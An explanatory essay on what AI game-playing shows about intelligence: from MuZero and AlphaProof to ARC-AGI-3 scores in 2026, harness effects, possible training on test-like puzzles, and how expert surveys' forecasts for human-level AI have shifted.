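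MuZero is a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and Atari by learning to predict the results of its own moves and searching through those predictions. Mankowitz, Broshear and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, used the method to shrink video files. A compression program must decide how much detail to discard from each frame while keeping the whole video within a target size. Raw quality is a poor score because some videos are much harder to compress than others, so the researchers had MuZero compete with its own past results on the same video, counting a better result as a win and a worse one as a loss. It made files 6.28% smaller on average than the standard software's own method did, at the same measured quality. The gain is modest, but video makes up a large part of internet traffic.

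In mathematics, DeepMind turned the search for faster algorithms into a game for one player. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) introduced AlphaTensor, which looks for ways to multiply two matrices, or grids of numbers, with as few multiplications as possible. The game starts with a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents the task. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the block and corresponds to one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros are left. Each move loses a point, so the algorithm with the fewest multiplications scores best. For two four-by-four grids, the school method takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaTensor found one that takes 47, though it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

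AlphaProof, a DeepMind system announced in 2024, applies AlphaZero's combination of learning and search to mathematical proofs. AlphaZero is the version of AlphaGo that learned chess, Go and shogi from self-play. AlphaProof's score comes from Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof and accepts or rejects it. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and together with a geometry program it reached silver-medal standard. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof then needed up to three days for a problem. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

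The most widespread descendants are today's language models. After training a model on text, developers give it large numbers of questions with checkable answers and reward it for correct ones. They check a mathematics question by comparing the final answer with the known one, and a programming task by running the code through a set of tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). This kind of training alone raised its model R1-Zero's score on a set of American competition problems from 15.6% to 71.0%. The training algorithm was related to PPO, which had trained OpenAI Five.

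Unlike the earlier systems, R1-Zero had learned from human text, so it could already read a question about trains or triangles before it received its first reward. Reinforcement learning became useful for a much wider range of tasks once the learner started with knowledge of the world. That fits Lake and colleagues' diagnosis, although the knowledge came from reading rather than from built-in concepts.

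### What skill at games is evidence of

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence. Developers can get a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough practice or built-in knowledge. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. On this view, needing 45,000 years of play counts against OpenAI Five, because a professional reaches a similar level in a few thousand hours.

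He also took it as a sign of brittleness that the public soon found ways to beat OpenAI Five. The public games are weak evidence for this, because fewer than one team in a hundred won. KataGo would have been a better example, but its weakness was discovered three years later.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus disputed DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had mastered Go without human knowledge. He pointed out that DeepMind's engineers had supplied the rules, a network design that suited the board and, above all, the procedure for searching through possible moves, none of which the program learned. He concluded that AI needs more built-in structure, and that researchers should study which structure to build in and stop minimising its role.

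MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go without using the rules to look ahead, so at least that piece of built-in knowledge was not essential. But it kept the search procedure, which Marcus also counts as built-in knowledge. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, counts search as the alternative to such knowledge. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that methods relying on human knowledge of a subject have repeatedly lost to general methods that use more computing power, and he gave learning and search as his two examples of general methods. Some of the disagreement is therefore about the meaning of "built-in knowledge".

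In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argue for continuing with reinforcement learning. They accept that the agents of the 2010s never got from closed problems with an exact reward to open-ended ones. Language models did so by learning from people, but Silver and Sutton think this will limit them to roughly what people already know. They expect the next advances to come from agents that act in the world over months or years and learn from what happens. The reward would come from measurements such as a user's heart rate, exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air, and the user's goals would determine which measurements count.

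Their main example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more through practice. It supports the claim that experience can take a system beyond its human examples. It gives much less support to the rest of the programme, because Lean provides fixed rules, easy restarts and perfect scoring, which the real world lacks. A system cannot test a hundred million diets on one user, and heart rate is a far less reliable measure of health than Lean's check is of a proof.

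If Silver and Sutton are right, an agent with long experience of many tasks should need less and less practice to learn a truly new one, until it needs about as much as a person. If its skills stay separate and each new one takes as much practice as the last, Chollet's objection stands. Tests with unfamiliar games, such as ARC-AGI-3, measure something close to how much practice an agent needs to learn a new task.

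To test Marcus's claim, researchers could train the same system with and without a built-in component, such as a ready-made notion of objects, using more and more computing power. Sutton's view implies that the component's advantage will shrink and eventually vanish, while Marcus's implies that it will last. The Breakout tests compared A3C with and without object data at only one small scale, where the data helped with two of the four new layouts.

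It also matters whether training on checkable tasks creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reports that much longer training enabled a model to solve some tasks that the original model failed on every attempt. Both studies used problems with checkable answers. A harder test of Silver and Sutton's claims would be whether an agent can steadily improve at a job whose results people can judge only slowly and imperfectly, such as managing a project or teaching a class.

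## How well do current systems learn games they have never seen?

In March 2026 the best language models scored at most 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored above 97%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved most levels in fewer moves than the typical person who finished them. But these games are small, turn-based puzzles, and the results for fast or very long games are older and much weaker. The scores also depend heavily on what information a model can retain from one move to the next.

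### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, built ARC-AGI-3 to test his idea that intelligence is the efficient acquisition of new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games from the foundation's own studio. The foundation published 25 of them as a demonstration, keeps 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and holds the other 55 under tighter restrictions for a competition.

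On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing one of up to five keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The screen changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later ones combine rules from earlier levels.

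The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic notions, for example that objects persist and can bounce, or that some of them pursue goals. The team considered two games too alike if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Except in the introductory levels, random play was meant to succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries.

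The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes 20 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores (10/20)², or 25%. Only moves in the game count, so time spent thinking between them doesn't affect the score. The testers stop an agent after five times the baseline number of actions, so the lowest possible score for a finished level is (1/5)², or 4%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third.

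At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Over 55 games, that adds up to 27.5% of the full score for one game. Finishing the first level of a five-level game at human speed earns about 6.7% of that game's score, so the model's total was equivalent to finishing about four first levels at that speed.

### What the human 100% means

ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished every level. Successful attempts typically took about eight minutes. ARC Prize counts only a player's first run because it wants to measure learning, and a second run would partly measure memory.

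The 100% therefore means that some people beat every game, not that a typical person does. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

On a discussion forum, momom2 called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to produce the gap. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but the choice of measure does not account for the whole gap, since 0.5% is also far below 48%, even allowing for the public games being easier.

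The baseline has also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline was originally the second-best of the ten players, and that the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. The 0.50% for Opus 4.6 comes from the paper's April revision, which uses the median instead.

### From 0.50% to 100% in eight months

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
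|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
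| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | Not stated |

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The October and November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one figure per model. Its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter run, so the later scores may come from similar conditions and can't be taken as a rise from 62.7%.

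In July, when GPT-5.6 Sol had just reached 7.8%, the newsletter writer Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the test would be obsolete by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued. It was obsolete months before then, at least with the more helpful harness.

The improvement is far from universal. In September xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05%. In November Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles on similar coloured grids, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at the older puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee skill at the games, where the model has to find its own evidence instead of being given a few worked examples from which to infer a rule.

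### Why Astra has two scores

A language model keeps no memory of its own between requests. For each move, the harness sends it information about the game so far, so the design of the harness determines what information from earlier play the model can use.

OpenAI looked into this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. It found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. This left the model with only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest material once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history can hold about 42 screens, while one late level in a public game takes people around 50 moves.

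OpenAI then ran the public games with two features it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised the old history when it grew too long. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score is for the public set of games and Opus 5's is for the semi-private set. Under the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and only 7.8% on the semi-private one. The article also reports that Chollet rejected harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

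For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize used two harnesses and published both results. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

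| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with reasoning effort set to none still beat the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like improvement, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

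The 62.7% figure is better for ranking models, but 99.9% seems fairer for judging whether a machine can learn these games. People taking the test could remember their thinking from one move to the next, and letting a model keep its reasoning gives it no hints about the games.

Researchers at Duke University studied a few public games and then built a harness with strategies for particular games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness contained some of its builders' understanding of the games, which did not carry over to the other game.

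### How Astra plays, and why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

Astra turns an unfamiliar game into a short set of written rules. It writes its notes in algebra-like shorthand. For example, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. Other notes list which part of a mechanism to extend or shorten, and in what order.

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had thought that AI systems might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

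Astra is expensive compared with human players. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

In OpenAI's announcement of the model, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt called the result "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize nevertheless declined to describe Astra as AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It explained that it had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and that the games are a narrow sample, with fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance.

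The second reason is a good one. But ARC Prize had earlier drawn a stronger conclusion from the gap between people and machines. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* introduced the human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The low score was good evidence that the models lacked something people have, and the high score now only removes that evidence.

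### Pokémon and other long games

Pokémon, in which a player explores a large map and trains creatures to fight, became a popular test of language models in 2025. A person finishes one of the early games in a few dozen hours. In February 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the screen image, a way to press buttons and a simple memory. Over tens of thousands of actions, the model beat three of the game's eight gym leaders. An earlier Claude model had failed to leave the house where the game begins.

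Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May, with more help. An independent developer's harness read data from the game's memory and described the map in text. Extra copies of the model planned routes and solved boulder puzzles. The first complete run took 813 hours, and the second, with an improved harness, took about half as long.

Google reported that Gemini tended to repeat old actions instead of making a new plan when the history grew very long, and that its reasoning got worse when its creatures were close to defeat. It also spent time looking for the tea, an item that exists only in later remakes of the game. Gemini had learned about the remakes from its training text and relied on that information over what was on the screen.

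Models have since come to need less help. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed by July 2026 using only the screen image. But the internet is full of Pokémon guides, so finishing the game is weak evidence of how well a model copes with something new. OpenAI also reports that Sol completed a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the end of Sol's training data. This is better evidence, although the training data could have included a great deal about the first Slay the Spire.

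### Action games and a real console

Most video games, unlike ARC-AGI-3, keep running while the player decides what to do. DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. To build it, DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model on recordings of people playing a range of games, together with descriptions of what they were doing. DeepMind left out the Viking survival game ASKA and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft, to test the agent on them.

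DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 did better than its predecessor on the two unseen games and came much closer to human success rates overall. It still had trouble with long tasks and remembered only a short stretch of its own play. DeepMind also tested it in worlds made by Genie 3, a model that generates an explorable scene from a written description. SIMA 2 could find its way around these new worlds and follow instructions, but a person was still telling it what to do, and finding that out is a large part of the problem in ARC-AGI-3.

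In 2025 John Carmack, the lead programmer of Doom, described a system that plays Atari games on a real console, using a camera to watch the screen and motors to move the joystick. An emulator normally stops while the agent chooses its next action, but the console keeps running, and every command takes effect slightly late. Carmack found that this delay hurt standard learning methods, and that even reading the score off the screen was difficult. His agents learned by reinforcement, as DQN did, and they ran into some of the same trouble as OpenAI's robot hand, even though the games were the same as on an emulator.

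The broadest test of everyday games is AI GameStore. Ying and colleagues modelled its 100 games on popular titles from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, then had people and seven leading models play each one for a short time. The best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves.

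Ying's team published those results in February 2026, before the summer's rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, so the results probably understate what newer models can do. They are still a reason not to treat the 2016 survey's random-game milestone as met. ARC-AGI-3's puzzles wait for the player, so progress on them doesn't establish that a model could learn a game chosen at random.

### Text first, then games

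Legg in 2011 and OpenAI in 2016 both expected AI to become broadly competent at games early, but several other abilities came first. Language models could write programs, summarise contracts and explain physics before they could reliably work out which coloured square was the player in a game. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had, by OpenAI's account, solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8% on puzzles that an untrained person can finish in minutes.

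Astra's play suggests why the order turned out like this. DQN and AlphaGo improved their responses over millions of moves, whereas Astra starts with concepts such as coordinates, rotation and search, presumably acquired from text and computer code, and applies them to each new game. When researchers let it run its own programs, it wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict patrols.

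The models needed more than training on text to get this far. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the first real progress on the older ARC puzzles to models that reason at length before they answer, an ability that developers strengthen with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning, the method from the 2010s, contributes to game play now, but it starts from a model that already knows a great deal.

Legg's 2011 milestone for machines approaching human level included learning games "from raw perception". In ARC-AGI-3, models receive each screen as text, one symbol per cell, so even a perfect score would meet only part of the milestone.

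### Learning on the spot or knowing already

A model can do well in a new game because it learns quickly or because its training has covered something similar. People bring prior knowledge too, but a model's training may include millions of puzzles made to resemble a particular test.

ARC Prize believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 on them, the model referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC uses that code for its colours, but the instructions had not mentioned it. A company can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After enough rounds, very little in the real test is unfamiliar to the model.

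Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. ARC Prize attributes the model's jump to 30% on that benchmark to stronger logical reasoning, but a test reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives some reason for doubt. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzles. That was level with two other models, and the gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

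In a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before it had made a move, so it cannot have learned them by playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of this type, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

This makes Astra's most impressive figure harder to interpret. Astra may need half as many moves as people because it draws better conclusions from each move, or because it guesses the rules from experience with similar games and so has less to explore. A score based on the number of moves gives equal credit for both.

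ARC Prize's data offer one way to distinguish agents that learn a game's rules from those that recognise them. For each game, ARC Prize estimates the fewest moves needed by someone who already knows the rules, and it records the best first attempts by people who don't. The difference is roughly the number of extra moves it takes to work out the rules. An agent that learns on the spot should need some of those extra moves early in a game, while one that comes close to the minimum from the first level probably recognised the rules.

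*DiG-bench* (2026), which tests how well models discover the rules of games, compares how they play with and without being told the rules. If a model does well only when told the rules, the obstacle was discovering them. One game remained unbeaten even when models were told the rules, so the difficulty there must have been in planning or carrying out the plan.

The same researchers made text-based imitations of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, replacing the grids with short strings of characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 29 steps per level on these, while people averaged 47. An early version of the same model had scored 0.40% on ARC Prize's own games. The imitations are only approximate, and the original games were public, but the contrast suggests that many of the failures in March came from trouble with large grids and long histories, and fewer from an inability to work out rules.

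A harness can also give a model knowledge of the games. Ashpreet Bedi, who builds software for AI agents, had an agent running on GPT-5.6 play all 25 public games until it scored 100%, writing manuals as it went. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using those manuals. The next version in that family, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 35% on the semi-private games, according to *Results*. The manuals are useful engineering, but a score obtained with them measures how well a model follows instructions.

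Even when Astra really learns a game, it keeps what it learns only in its notes and stored reasoning, and the model itself does not change. If the harness discards that material, Astra has to learn the game again on its next attempt. Legg's complaint that models can't build up new skills over months, as a person does in a new job, therefore applies even if Astra scores well.

### Do game scores track usefulness at work?

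Comparing scores over time can't show whether models that learn new games faster also do better in unfamiliar jobs. Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on almost any two tests will rise together. A proper study would compare models of similar general ability under the same harness, but the available comparisons are much cruder.

A model can be useful while failing at the ARC-AGI-3 games. *ARC-AGI-3*, written when no leading model scored above 0.5%, says that AI coding tools had already found a substantial market. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI launched Astra without a result on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work. OpenAI's definition of AGI depends on such work, so Astra's 99.9% score on the games did not establish whether it met that definition.

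The November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had mixed results. It gained 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional assignments and 6.2 points on a new version of GDPval, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that the model's score on an independent coding index stayed at 53. On a broad index of AI ability it scored 62, three points below Claude Fable 5.2, which has the lower score on ARC-AGI-3. The leading models are now so close to 100% on the games that their scores there can no longer show differences of that size.

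Users complained that GPT-6.2 Astra interrupted long tasks with odd questions, repeated steps in a loop and gave answers that were hard to interpret. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi judged it more intelligent than its predecessors but a step back in "many forms of usefulness", and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work.

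## How have expert surveys moved their date for human-level AI?

Between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers' combined forecast for human-level AI stayed close to 2060. It fell to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in December 2024. The drop came after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had made language models famous. The forecast had hardly moved while programs were beating champions at StarCraft and Dota 2. The direction of the change is much clearer than the dates, because differences in question wording shift the dates by decades.

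### Six surveys in twelve years

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports 19 known surveys on the timing of human-level AI, the earliest from 1972. The first of the best-known recent surveys was by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who in 2012 and 2013 questioned people at two conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Their questionnaire, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), asked for the dates by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of human-level AI.

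The research group AI Impacts has since run four rounds of its own survey. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which added three more conferences and a journal.

AI Impacts collected the answers to its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

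| Survey | Sample | Response rate | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 people in four groups | 31% | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 NeurIPS and ICML authors | 21% | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 NeurIPS and ICML authors | About 20% | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
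| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 NeurIPS and ICML authors | About 17% | HLMI | 2059 or 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 15% | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six venues | 10% | HLMI | 2042 |

The 2022 survey has two dates because AI Impacts first published 2059, then got 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. The date moved earlier in the 2023 survey, by 12 years in some accounts and 13 in others, depending on which 2022 figure they use.

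Müller and Bostrom asked different people about an easier target, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 at the top of the table doesn't mean that experts changed their minds. A 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh is a fairer comparison for the 2016 date because its question was almost identical to AI Impacts'. As *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes, Walsh's AI experts gave a median of 2061 and his roboticists 2065, so the late date was not limited to people in machine learning. The non-experts he asked said 2039.

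### One set of answers, four dates

Anyone who looks up the 2016 forecast may find 2056, 2057, 2058 or 2061. All four dates come from the same answers.

The date 2061 comes from averaging the lopsided curves (gamma distributions) that AI Impacts fitted to each person's three answers. The average curve passed 50% after 45 years.

The date 2056 comes from the median answer, 40 years, without any averaging of curves. The two methods differ because people who expect a very long wait affect an average more than they affect a median. Take three forecasters, each of whom believes in a constant yearly chance:

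| Forecaster's own 50% date | Probability after 40 years |
|---|---|
| 20 years away | 75% |
| 40 years away | 50% |
| 200 years away | 13% |
| Average | 46% |

The median answer is 40 years, but the averaged curve passes 50% only after about 46.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* itself gives 2057 when it compares its median with Walsh's. Zhang and colleagues got 2058 from the 2016 data by taking the median of the numbers that define each person's curve, a method less affected by extreme answers. None of these dates is a mistake, and five years is a small difference for a forecast this uncertain. But someone who compares 2056 from one article with 2060 from another could see a trend where none exists.

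Averaging the years directly would not give a useful forecast. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that in the 2023 data, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. Some respondents had written "never", which AI Impacts entered as 100 million years.

Adamczewski also found fault with the curves. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points, and he judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90% probability after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he substituted curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed. AI Impacts' method of combining the answers is open to criticism, but it affects the forecast much less than how the question is asked.

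### Asking for a year or for a probability

For HLMI, as for the game milestones, half the respondents name years and the other half give probabilities, in this case for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. (For other milestones the last deadline is 50 years. The 40 was a slip in 2016 that AI Impacts has kept for consistency.)

Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of human-level AI at 2040, 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two.

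The effect is just as plain in the raw answers. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the probability by a given deadline gave a median of 30% for 20 years and 50% only for 40 years. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, when respondents who named years expected a wait 57% shorter than those who gave probabilities.

Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts. One possible reason for the gap is that respondents see deadlines of up to 40 years in the probability version and take such a wait to be normal. Respondents who fill in an empty box get no such hint. Whatever the reason, many respondents evidently don't have a settled date in mind.

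### Every task or every job

A larger gap opens when AI Impacts asks about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation:

| Round | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2023 the median respondent who gave probabilities thought full automation had only a 10% chance of being feasible within 50 years.

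Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap but offer several possibilities. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents may also think of jobs as physical and tasks as mental, or take "full automation" to mean that employers have actually replaced everyone, although they were told to think about feasibility.

The order of the questions may also affect the answers. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. In 2023 their most common choices were in computing and mathematics, the category closest to their own work.

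The 2016 answers show the contradiction for a single job, AI researcher. Respondents who had studied in North America expected HLMI in 74 years, but thought it would take about 124 years to automate AI research. Machines that do every task better than people could also do AI research, so at least one of these dates must be wrong. I suspect that people asked about a familiar job think of awkward parts they overlook when asked about "every task", but the surveys can't confirm this.

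Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of the same question and combines the answers. For 2023 this gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He would rather people quoted the 20% and 80% dates than the 50% date. Giving the two questions equal weight is a judgment call, but the usual alternative is to quote the HLMI date alone. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 results, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates and the other 13 gave neither.

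Respondents also disagree far more than any combined date suggests. By Adamczewski's figures, a quarter of them gave automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. Few seem to realise how much they disagree, since only 10% answered "a lot" when AI Impacts asked some of them how much they differed from the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI.

So 2042 is a poor guide to the year, or even the decade, in which human-level AI will arrive. The changes between survey rounds are more reliable, because AI Impacts has kept its main questions almost identical since 2016 and their wording should affect the answers in the same way each time.

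### Who answers

People who expect the most from AI may well be the ones who go into AI research, which would make their forecasts too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Most invited researchers also don't respond. When Grace presented the 2023 results on a forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly doubted the value of a survey with a 15% response rate. She suspected that researchers who saw little risk in AI had not opened it and would have answered differently.

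Grace replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in 2025. She points out that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey this large, and that a recent survey of similar size got 4%. AI Impacts writes individually to every author it can find, pays $50 and describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few people quit when they reached the questions about human extinction.

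Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. Only 10.3% of respondents said this impact was a particular interest of theirs.

That is a good answer to lilly's objection about risk, but it doesn't settle the matter for dates. Here the evidence is more indirect, and most of it suggests that the published dates are slightly too late:

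- **Region.** Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest in 2023, and they were only 84% as likely to respond. In 2016 the gap was much larger, with Asian respondents expecting a wait of 30 years and North Americans 74.
- **Employer.** Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts draws on. If their staff think as Hassabis does, their absence makes the combined date later.
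- **Reluctant respondents.** Müller and Bostrom put extra pressure on 17 of the most-cited researchers who had not replied. Two gave in, and according to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, both expected human-level AI earlier than the group's average.

Two people are weak evidence, but in 2016 AI Impacts also compared respondents with a sample of people who had ignored the invitation. The non-respondents had more citations and had been in the field longer (11.1 years against 8.6), but among respondents neither citations nor years in the field predicted the date they gave for human-level AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates.

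These checks can't detect a difference of opinion unrelated to region, seniority or employer. Grace accepts this and also considers the inconsistency between wordings a serious limitation. She describes the forecasts as "rough estimates".

### What eight uneventful years should have done

A date that stays at 2060 for six years looks like a forecast that nobody has revised. In fact it takes good news to keep it there. Suppose that a forecaster in 2016 puts the median 45 years away and believes that HLMI has the same chance of arriving in every year. The probability that it has still not arrived after *t* years is:

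$$P(T > t) = 2^{-t/45}$$

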